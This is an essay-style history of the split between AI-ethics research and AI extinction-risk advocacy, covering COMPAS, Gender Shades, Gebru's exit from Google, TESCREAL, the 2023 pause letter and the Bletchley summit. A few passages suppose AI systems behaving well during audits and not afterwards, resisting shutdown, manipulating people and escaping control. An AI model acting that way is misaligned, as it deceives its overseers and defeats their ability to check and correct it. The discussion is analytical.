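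The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship in a formula. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

"Precision" here means the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates (p), their false-positive rates have to differ. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and one-third for group B, which accounts for the threefold gap. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

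In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The only two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires one of these exceptions to be approximately true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a human estimating risks would face the same problem as a program.

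Some of ProPublica's critics took this to mean that the unequal error rates were no sign of bias. Such a gap can appear without any prejudice in the program, but this does not prove that COMPAS was fair, since the base rates count arrests, not crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest a larger share of the offenders there, and a program that predicts arrests will learn the difference. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called this preexisting bias. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. The scores may have reflected other differences, such as education and employment, but these are correlated with race in the United States.

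*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica's reporters selected cases had inflated the overall rate of reoffending, which it calculated should have been about 36 per cent instead of 45. The correction hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Chouldechova concluded that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that much depends on how a court uses the score. False positives harm defendants if a high score leads to a longer sentence or denial of bail, but may benefit them if it leads to help with finding work. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to say which definition of fairness should be used. Someone has to choose one, in Weizenbaum's sense of the word, and the defendants in Broward had no say in that choice.

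### Gender Shades

As a student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, went on to measure how well commercial programs handled faces like hers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

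Existing collections of test photographs were no use for this, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified the members' skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru then compared darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

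This method has a parallel in American civil-rights law. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised courts for considering race and sex discrimination only separately. An employer could hire Black men and white women, turn away Black women, and seem not to discriminate by race or sex. Average accuracy can hide similar disparities in software. The three programs were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, but nearly all the errors fell outside one group.

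| Company | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | The same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 21 points | 2 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 34 points | 4 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34 points | 17 points |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very poor. To check whether the African photographs were just of lower quality, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison with only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but misclassified 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

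They sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, an engineering student in Toronto, repeated the test in August 2018, they found the improvements shown in the last column. Amazon's program, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The difference between Amazon and the other three suggests that public embarrassment had some effect, though nobody knows how Amazon's program had performed a year earlier.

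The companies' own claims also needed checking. IBM announced an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the faces that its program classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

The better scores left several problems unresolved. The programs may have improved on portraits like these but not on blurred street photographs, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect. A US government test of 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or African American people than two white people. To make its data more diverse, IBM collected people's photographs from the website Flickr without asking them. Even a perfectly accurate program could make it easier for police to track the people whom the old one failed to recognise.

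For these reasons, many researchers wanted limits on the technology as well as better versions of it. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, promotes a proposal for a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. In June 2020, during nationwide protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

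### Workshops, an institute and a conference

By then the subject had its own workshop and conferences. The workshop, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, first met in December 2014, alongside a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. It gave computer scientists a place to turn legal and moral ideas into definitions they could test. A full conference, later called FAccT, followed in New York in February 2018, and *Gender Shades* appeared in its first proceedings. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society, began the same year.

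Much of the early work borrowed from civil-rights law. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may have to justify a test that screens out one group far more than another, even if the employer meant no harm. As a rule of thumb, regulators suspect disparate impact when one group's success rate is below four-fifths of another's. The managers in the earlier hiring example hired women at half the rate of men, well below that threshold. Other ideas came from psychological testing, where, as Chouldechova notes, people had long checked whether a score means the same thing for different groups.

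Another influence was science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", that the design of a machine can determine who has power over whom. A researcher trained in this field would ask why a county wants to score its defendants before asking how accurate the scores are.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. It brought these interests together under four themes: rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and "safety and critical infrastructure", which did not include superintelligence.

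Whittaker also worked at Google, where she helped link this research to labour organising. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. That November Whittaker helped organise a walkout by about 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers saw employees as people who could refuse to build something, an idea that was less common among researchers worried about extinction who had joined laboratories to influence them.

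### Why the two strands hardly recognised each other

People usually came to the two strands by different routes. Raji, for example, ran a programme that taught coding in low-income neighbourhoods of Toronto and Mississauga. In *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (2019), she compared AI firms that pleaded inexperience to a builder who cuts corners on a bridge. A typical recruit to the extinction strand had read Yudkowsky's essays or taken career advice from effective altruists. There were exceptions on both sides, and Kleinberg and colleagues' proof is the kind of work that many LessWrong readers would enjoy.

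The two fields also learned to trust different evidence, with ethics researchers relying mainly on tests of existing products and safety researchers on theory, and they published in different places. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,550 papers from the two fields. They took their ethics papers from two conferences but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone. They also found that the fields shared concerns, such as transparency and weak governance.

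Safety and ethics researchers differed most deeply over what counts as an explanation for a failure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes safety researchers as tracing a failure to a badly specified goal, and ethics researchers as tracing it to institutions that reproduce old inequalities. Either explanation fits COMPAS. A reader of Bostrom could point out that it was built around the wrong goal, because it predicted arrests when its users cared about crimes. But a better goal would not have ended the dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness required, and a county that wanted to lock up fewer people might not have wanted the program at all.

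So people in each strand had reasons to overlook the other that involved no ill will. An effective altruist who ranked problems by scale and neglect would see a flaw that Microsoft could largely fix in a few months as minor compared with human extinction. Someone who audited products could not yet audit superintelligence. In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's investigation, Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They mentioned fairness and privacy among the other problems that AI raises, but left them to other people.

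## From coexistence to open conflict, 2016–2022

In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Kate Crawford publicly complained about the two strands' neglect of each other. Crawford was then a researcher at Microsoft and co-founded the AI Now Institute the following year. In her New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Crawford (2016) called the alarm over superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples of those problems included a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, Nikon camera software that wrongly detected Asian people as blinking, and the COMPAS scores that ProPublica had examined a month before.

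In the closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, she also remarked that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". This may help explain why people who had little to fear from a biased court program worried more about superintelligence, though it doesn't show whether that fear is justified.

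That October Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo took the complaint to scientists in *Nature*. *There is a blind spot in AI research* pointed out that hospitals and courts already relied on autonomous systems, yet researchers had no agreed way to measure the lasting effects on people. It called for "social-systems analyses" alongside the engineering. Researchers studying an app that checks whether patients take their medicine, for instance, would also ask how it changes the relationship between doctor and patient.

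The extinction strand could be just as dismissive. Bostrom and Tegmark both suggested that the dangers of superintelligence dwarf anything that current AI does.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, tried to settle the dispute almost as soon as it began. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between the two kinds of threat, because some actions would help with both. Baum (2018) developed this argument at length in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He called the sides "presentists" and "futurists", and traced the ethics of many futurists to the principle that every life counts equally, including future lives. Baum found it ironic that this principle leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to ignore it for the sake of the distant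 future.

Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. On this view, Crawford and Bostrom are allies against engineers who think the consequences are someone else's responsibility. Baum thought the allies could persuade more researchers to care about consequences, bring AI experts into government, and work on technical problems that matter for both weak and powerful systems. His example of such work was *Concrete Problems*, which Amodei said people from both factions had praised.

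Part of the offer was less neutral than it looked, because Baum expected some researchers who started out concerned about discrimination to go on to think about future generations, as many futurists had. A scholar of discrimination could reasonably see this as a plan to recruit her colleagues.

In a 2019 comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested that each side could gain from the other. In their view, people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and collaborations, since these may affect what comes later. People who study present harms could use the other side's experience of forecasting and planning for things that might go wrong.

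Both proposals kept the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels were part of the problem, because they run together four separate questions:

- Is the research about current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Is it about immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Are the problems well understood or speculative?
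- Does it cover harms of every size or mainly the most extreme?

The answers can differ for the same system. COMPAS was an existing program, but if its scores kept people in jail and out of work, their children might also grow up poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect the lasting effects of current systems because these effects fitted neither label. They also found writers who defined the two terms on different scales. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

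The labels also encouraged people to misread each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence soon, and concluded that they did not consider it a threat. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. More generally, they saw a tension between working on the most extreme harms and the most certain ones, which might explain much of the division.

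Their questions are clearer than the labels, but clearer terms do little to reassure someone who suspects the other side's motives. The proposals also came more from one side. Baum worked at an institute for catastrophic risks and Prunkl at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, while nobody from AI Now co-wrote any of the three papers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument, called the divide artificial but also "sore and contentious".

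In January 2021, *Bridging the Gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, suggested an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. By then, a dispute at Google had made agreement much harder.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

In October 2020 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues submitted a paper to FAccT, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), asking whether language models had become too big. Language models are programs that learn to predict words from the words around them. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 500 times as many.

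Their first objection was environmental. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. This was an extreme case, because the procedure included an automatic search for the best design. Training an ordinary version of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair to harm people who were unlikely to benefit from the models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

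Bender and colleagues also argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more varied. Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the text on the internet, and the way developers gather and filter it can narrow the range of views further. When a collection is too big for anyone to examine, nobody knows which prejudices a model has picked up from it. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

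The "stochastic parrot" in the paper's title is a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning, as ELIZA's users did in the 1960s, and may take abusive or false text seriously. People still dispute whether language models understand anything, but the paper's arguments about cost and data do not depend on the answer.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

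Google told Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it. According to Vice, she offered to remove her name if the company met certain conditions, such as explaining how it had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise negotiate a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal email list about Google's treatment of women and of her paper. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

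Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out research on reducing some of the harms it described (Fortune, 2020). He also complained that she had shared it a day before the deadline, when internal review takes two weeks (AI News, 2021). In an email quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, another manager accepted her resignation but wanted her employment to end sooner than she had proposed because of her message to the list.

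According to Information Age, Gebru replied, "I hadn't resigned." She said she had set conditions and had promised to answer when she got back from holiday.

The two accounts agree on most of what happened. Gebru had said she might leave, and Google decided she would leave at once. Dean's criticism of the paper is harder to judge, since any reviewer may reasonably object to missing research. But Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* notes that FAccT accepted the paper nine days after she lost her job, so the conference's reviewers thought it good enough.

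Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru and worked on the paper, announced in February 2021 that Google had fired her too, as Fortune (2021) reported. Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. The paper appeared in March and listed one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

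The paper attracted public attention after Gebru's announcement. Tech Brew (2021) noted that search traffic for "large language models" rose from zero to 100 the following week, apparently on an index where 100 is the peak.

### Distrust of company research

Some academics stopped reviewing Google's papers in protest. This mattered because AI conferences depend on volunteer reviewers, and Google contributed more research to them than anyone else (VentureBeat, 2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the circumstances of Gebru's departure had affected people, but CNN Business still described growing distrust of the company's research.

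The distrust was reasonable. If a company's researchers write ten sound papers about its products, five favourable and five critical, and managers block four of the critical ones, outsiders see five favourable papers and one critical one. They could check every calculation in those six without discovering that four others had been blocked.

Gebru responded by leaving industry. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her announcement, she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members work from where they live instead of moving to a technology hub. It started with about $3.7 million from foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, which may also dislike some findings but don't sell language models. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI nearly the same amount in 2017.

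The extinction strand had no part in the dispute at Google, but it had close ties to other AI companies. Some of its members founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company was about to build large language models. People who had just watched Google push out critics of its current products found it suspicious that companies welcomed critics of hypothetical ones. Bristow and colleagues report a lasting grievance that companies punished some researchers for raising present harms but now invest in the extinction strand's concerns, or at least claim to take them seriously. The comparison is a little unfair to the extinction strand, since Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over their own disagreements in the same winter that Google dismissed Gebru.

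By the end of 2022 the hostility was open. In a *Wired* essay published weeks after FTX's collapse, Gebru accused effective altruists of promoting a dangerous kind of "AI safety". She argued that their billionaire donors, in the name of preventing a future catastrophe, were paying for a race to build ever larger models, and that this race was already harming people.

### The distraction argument

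Her essay made the charge that Crawford had made in 2016, but with more attention to money and companies. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The public, funders and lawmakers have limited attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction captures a large share of both.
3. AI companies gain from this, so they encourage it.
4. People whom AI harms now therefore get less help than they otherwise would.

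The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues explain how the capture works in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. Catastrophe "sells too well", they write, and a biased algorithm or a loss of privacy looks trivial next to the end of humanity. Companies might gain because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful, and because a law aimed at future superintelligence may not cover today's hiring software. Bristow and colleagues add that critics think the story also helps companies recruit.

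The conclusion does not depend on the claim about companies, since victims of present harms could lose attention even if every company hated talk of extinction. The claim matters because it suggests why the imbalance would persist and gives people a reason to doubt the sincerity of those who warn of extinction.

The two groups compete more for some resources than for others. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature passes only a few laws on technology in a year, and a young machine-learning researcher can take only one job at a time. Donations seem less contested. Baum observed that, for people who think mainly about the distant future, work on advanced AI competes with work on nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all with work on near-term AI. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding work on AI, it would probably have spent more on preventing pandemics rather than given the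 money to DAIR.

The two worries can also support each other. Alarm about extinction might help to pass a law that lets outsiders test AI systems before release, and those tests could reveal prejudice as well as dangerous abilities. As in Häggström's example, work on societal harms could then gain attention even as its share of the total fell. Researchers have since used experiments and records to investigate whether this happens.

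Another reply is that companies also resist regulation meant to prevent extinction. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. This is evidence against the idea that such rules are simply what the industry wants. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that predictions of extinction are good for business, because a company could benefit from the publicity and still fight any law based on the predictions.

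Calling the danger of extinction a "distraction" also assumes that it doesn't deserve the attention it gets. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent thinks it does deserve attention, so the argument will not persuade them. A more modest version could. Extinction might be a real danger and still get more headlines than are useful for preventing it, while other problems get none.

### The reverse charge

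Members of the extinction strand complain in turn that research on present harms will not help once AI becomes much more capable. Bristow and colleagues report that they compare it to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit worked because a face-classification program cannot detect that it is being tested and can do nothing except label faces. An AI system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn could behave well during an audit and stop doing so afterward.

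The movement's members also complain that critics often reply with mockery. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" may be a fair joke about its faults, but it does not address what later models might do if companies connect them to other software and let them act on their own.

The charge has some force against specific technical fixes, since adding darker-skinned faces to a training set will not stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. It is weaker against laws and institutions, because a right for outsiders to inspect AI systems, or legal protection for employees who speak out, would be useful however capable the systems are. Baum made a similar point about professional norms, which could last until technology that now seems distant arrives. The charge also applies to the extinction strand's own experiments on weak systems.

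### TESCREAL

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, shifted the argument about the extinction strand from its effects to its origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, and modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Gebru and Torres published the full thesis in *First Monday* in April 2024.

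Gebru and Torres argue that the movements descend from eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leader of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists rejected compulsion and hoped people would choose to improve themselves through technology, but Gebru and Torres see this as a second wave of the same project. They trace it through the Extropians to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to the donors and companies now trying to build AGI.

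Torres also argues that this history affects what the movement's words mean. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) notes that Bostrom's "existential risk" covers anything that would prevent a future full of digital posthumans, so never building superintelligence would itself count as a catastrophe. On this reading, an "aligned" AI is one that brings about the posthuman future. Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "pro-extinctionist" because posthumans would replace people like us. Grba similarly objects that Bostrom's definition would put a fair and peaceful society that lasted for ages without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust.

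Much of this history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' email list, the Singularity Institute set out to build superintelligence, and Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk partly by the loss of a transhuman future. Other links are weaker. Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose long before the Extropians, effective altruism began with global poverty, and Russell and Hinton came to the subject from AI research. Most people who now work on alignment do not use the word as Torres says it was used. *Concrete Problems* uses the example of a cleaning robot, which serves no cosmic purpose, and Coxon warns about people being killed, regardless of what might come after them.

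The argument for extinction risk could be sound even if every historical claim were true. None of its five premises is about eugenics or posthumans, and someone who detests both could accept all five. Ideas often have disreputable origins. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, a modern form of which ProPublica used in its investigation of COMPAS.

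Critics of the thesis also object that it groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Kurzweil looks forward to it. Torres can answer that they want the same future and disagree only about how to reach it safely. That may be true of Yudkowsky, who still hopes for a transhumanist future, but many others who fear AI do not want one. Bristow and colleagues report that people inside and outside the extinction strand make a similar reply, that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its first proponents believed.

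The origins matter more when the argument relies on personal judgement. With an estimate like Hubinger's ten per cent, it is reasonable to ask what he and his colleagues have read and whom they talk to. The origins also matter in deciding which goals a superintelligence should have. If a small group with unusual hopes for the future chose those goals, most of the world might object to the result even if the machine carried them out exactly.

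## Extinction risk reaches governments, 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, few governments had done more than briefly mention the risk of human extinction from AI. Less than a year later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI, and Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test it.

ChatGPT made AI's progress obvious to people who had never read an argument about it. A minister who knew nothing about instrumental goals could try it and draw her own conclusions, but those could just as easily have been about errors, prejudice or the writers whose work it was trained on as about extinction. A series of public warnings between March and May 2023 turned much of the discussion towards extinction.

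### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March and published about a week later. The institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) adds that other AI research could continue and that products already on sale could stay on sale.

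The institute's 2015 letter had not mentioned extinction. The 2023 letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It also asked about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, so people could sign it without sharing the fear of extinction. The signers included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks.

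On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on AI development. By 5 May there were 27,565, and Bristow and colleagues give a later total of over 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute then began to verify new names (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

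No leading laboratory paused. Musk himself had set up an AI company, xAI, that same month, and his foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague at Google, objected that nobody could tell what the request meant by "more powerful than GPT-4". A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but better methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount.

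### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written "Stochastic Parrots", answered the pause letter on 31 March in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023). They had a particular reason to be annoyed, because the letter cites their paper first among its evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" is dangerous, even though the paper argues that language models string words together without understanding them.

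Despite the angry tone, the letter and the reply have a good deal in common:

| Issue | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training more powerful models | Stop for at least six months | Regulate what companies build, instead of debating only how fast they build it |
| AI-generated media | Mark it, so that people can tell it from the real thing | Agrees |
| Transparency | Independent audits, certification and tracking of powerful systems | Companies must document and disclose their training data and model designs |
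| Accountability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Companies must answer for what their products put out |
| Cause of the danger | A race to build minds that nobody can understand or control | The pursuit of profit, and the way companies make and use AI now |
| Who should decide | Independent experts and policymakers, not "unelected tech leaders" | The people AI affects most, not technology leaders or the academics who depend on their money |
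| Society's response | Prepare for economic and political disruption | Build machines that suit people, instead of adapting society to the machines |

Without giving up any of their beliefs, people trying to prevent extinction and people studying AI's societal harms could both have supported a single law requiring companies to label AI-generated pictures, allow audits, disclose their training data and pay for the harm they cause.

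The disagreement about the cause of the danger is harder to settle. A pause in making AI more capable makes sense if the danger comes from what AI may become able to do, but it would not address danger from what companies do with AI, because GPT-4 and every weaker system would stay in use. The reply mentions workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI models, and a six-month halt to the training of larger models would not help them. Gebru and her colleagues also thought that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" encourage people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the program instead of its makers.

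They were unfair to claim that the letter addresses none of today's harms. One of their own examples is the spread of synthetic media, which is the subject of the letter's first question, and the letter proposes marking such media. They were right that it does not mention exploited workers or data taken without permission. But they dismissed the dangers of advanced AI as hypothetical and blamed longtermism for the concern about them, without saying which step of the argument that AI could cause extinction is wrong.

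Gebru and her colleagues wanted a say for migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. Experts on whether a superintelligence would escape control have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should run, even though these groups can't answer that question themselves. The pause letter gives the affected public no role except through its governments.

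### Yudkowsky asks for a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In the 2000s, his institute had considered a treaty against advanced AI too hard to enforce, but he called for one in an essay for TIME on 29 March.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every specialised chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of such chips, he argued that the others should be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes, but he explained two days later that he meant conventional strikes and that the risk was retaliation by a nuclear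 power. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Effective altruists disagreed about the essay on their forum, in a discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Some said he was only being honest about what it takes to treat AI like nuclear weapons. One commenter thought the plan made sense for someone almost certain of catastrophe but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20 per cent. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent, for example, could hardly defend a policy that added several percentage points to the chance of nuclear war.

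Others feared that the essay would alienate the public. It doesn't seem to have hurt the cause's visibility, since a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing the next day.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Neural-network researchers could not discount him as easily as they had Russell, because his work had made ChatGPT possible.

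*'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he thought Google had acted responsibly. He had once expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. He worried about fake images and lost jobs as well as about control, and he did not sign the pause letter. Two days after news of his resignation, he told a conference at MIT that AI systems could learn how to manipulate people by reading everything humans have written, and so would not need to control anything directly. He admitted that he might be wrong about all this.

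The welcome Hinton received angered people who had warned earlier. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Mitchell asked why he had not spoken up during his decade of influence at Google, especially when the company pushed Gebru out. Hinton added to the anger on CNN by calling Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now, replied in *Fast Company Middle East* that the earliest and most specific warnings had generally come from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that people seemed to believe the warnings only when they came from "the father".

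Whittaker's complaint is about who gets heard, and it would be fair even if Hinton were right about the larger danger. His prestige was a good reason to take his view of neural networks seriously, but it was no guide to how much money or attention each danger deserved.

That same week, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to discuss what officials described as both near-term and long-term risks.

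### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

The pause letter had made about a dozen demands, any of which could give someone a reason not to sign, but the statement made none. More than 350 researchers and executives initially signed it, and this time the organisers confirmed the signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The three executives had not signed the pause letter, which would have delayed their companies' work for six months.

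IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) notes that LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign. Neither did the leaders of Meta, his employer. LeCun considered the fear of extinction preposterous. Gebru and Bender stayed away because they thought such statements helped AI companies.

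In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Altman's behaviour gave some grounds for the question, since he seemed more comfortable with regulation of future superintelligence than with rules for products he was already selling. Six days before the statement appeared, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law being negotiated there, though he soon took this back.

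But not all companies that wanted to sell AI talked about extinction. Meta's leaders refused to sign, and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that such talk harmed practical policy. They would have had as much reason as Altman to spread fear of extinction if it were simply good advertising. Bengio, unlike Hinton and LeCun, had never taken a job at a technology giant.

The statement helped the cause despite its lack of detail. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament.

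### The Bletchley Park summit

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November. He chose Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes. The subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

The first day included four round tables on risk. One was about misuse, such as using AI to help with biological or cyber attacks, another about sudden jumps in AI's abilities, and a third about loss of control. Only the fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The British government said it did not mean to play these threats down, but thought existing international talks and national laws could deal with them better.

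This is partly reasonable, since no country can protect itself alone from an AI that escapes control elsewhere. But the reassurance was weaker in Britain than it sounded, because the government had decided not to propose a general AI law, and a bill then before Parliament would have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions about people.

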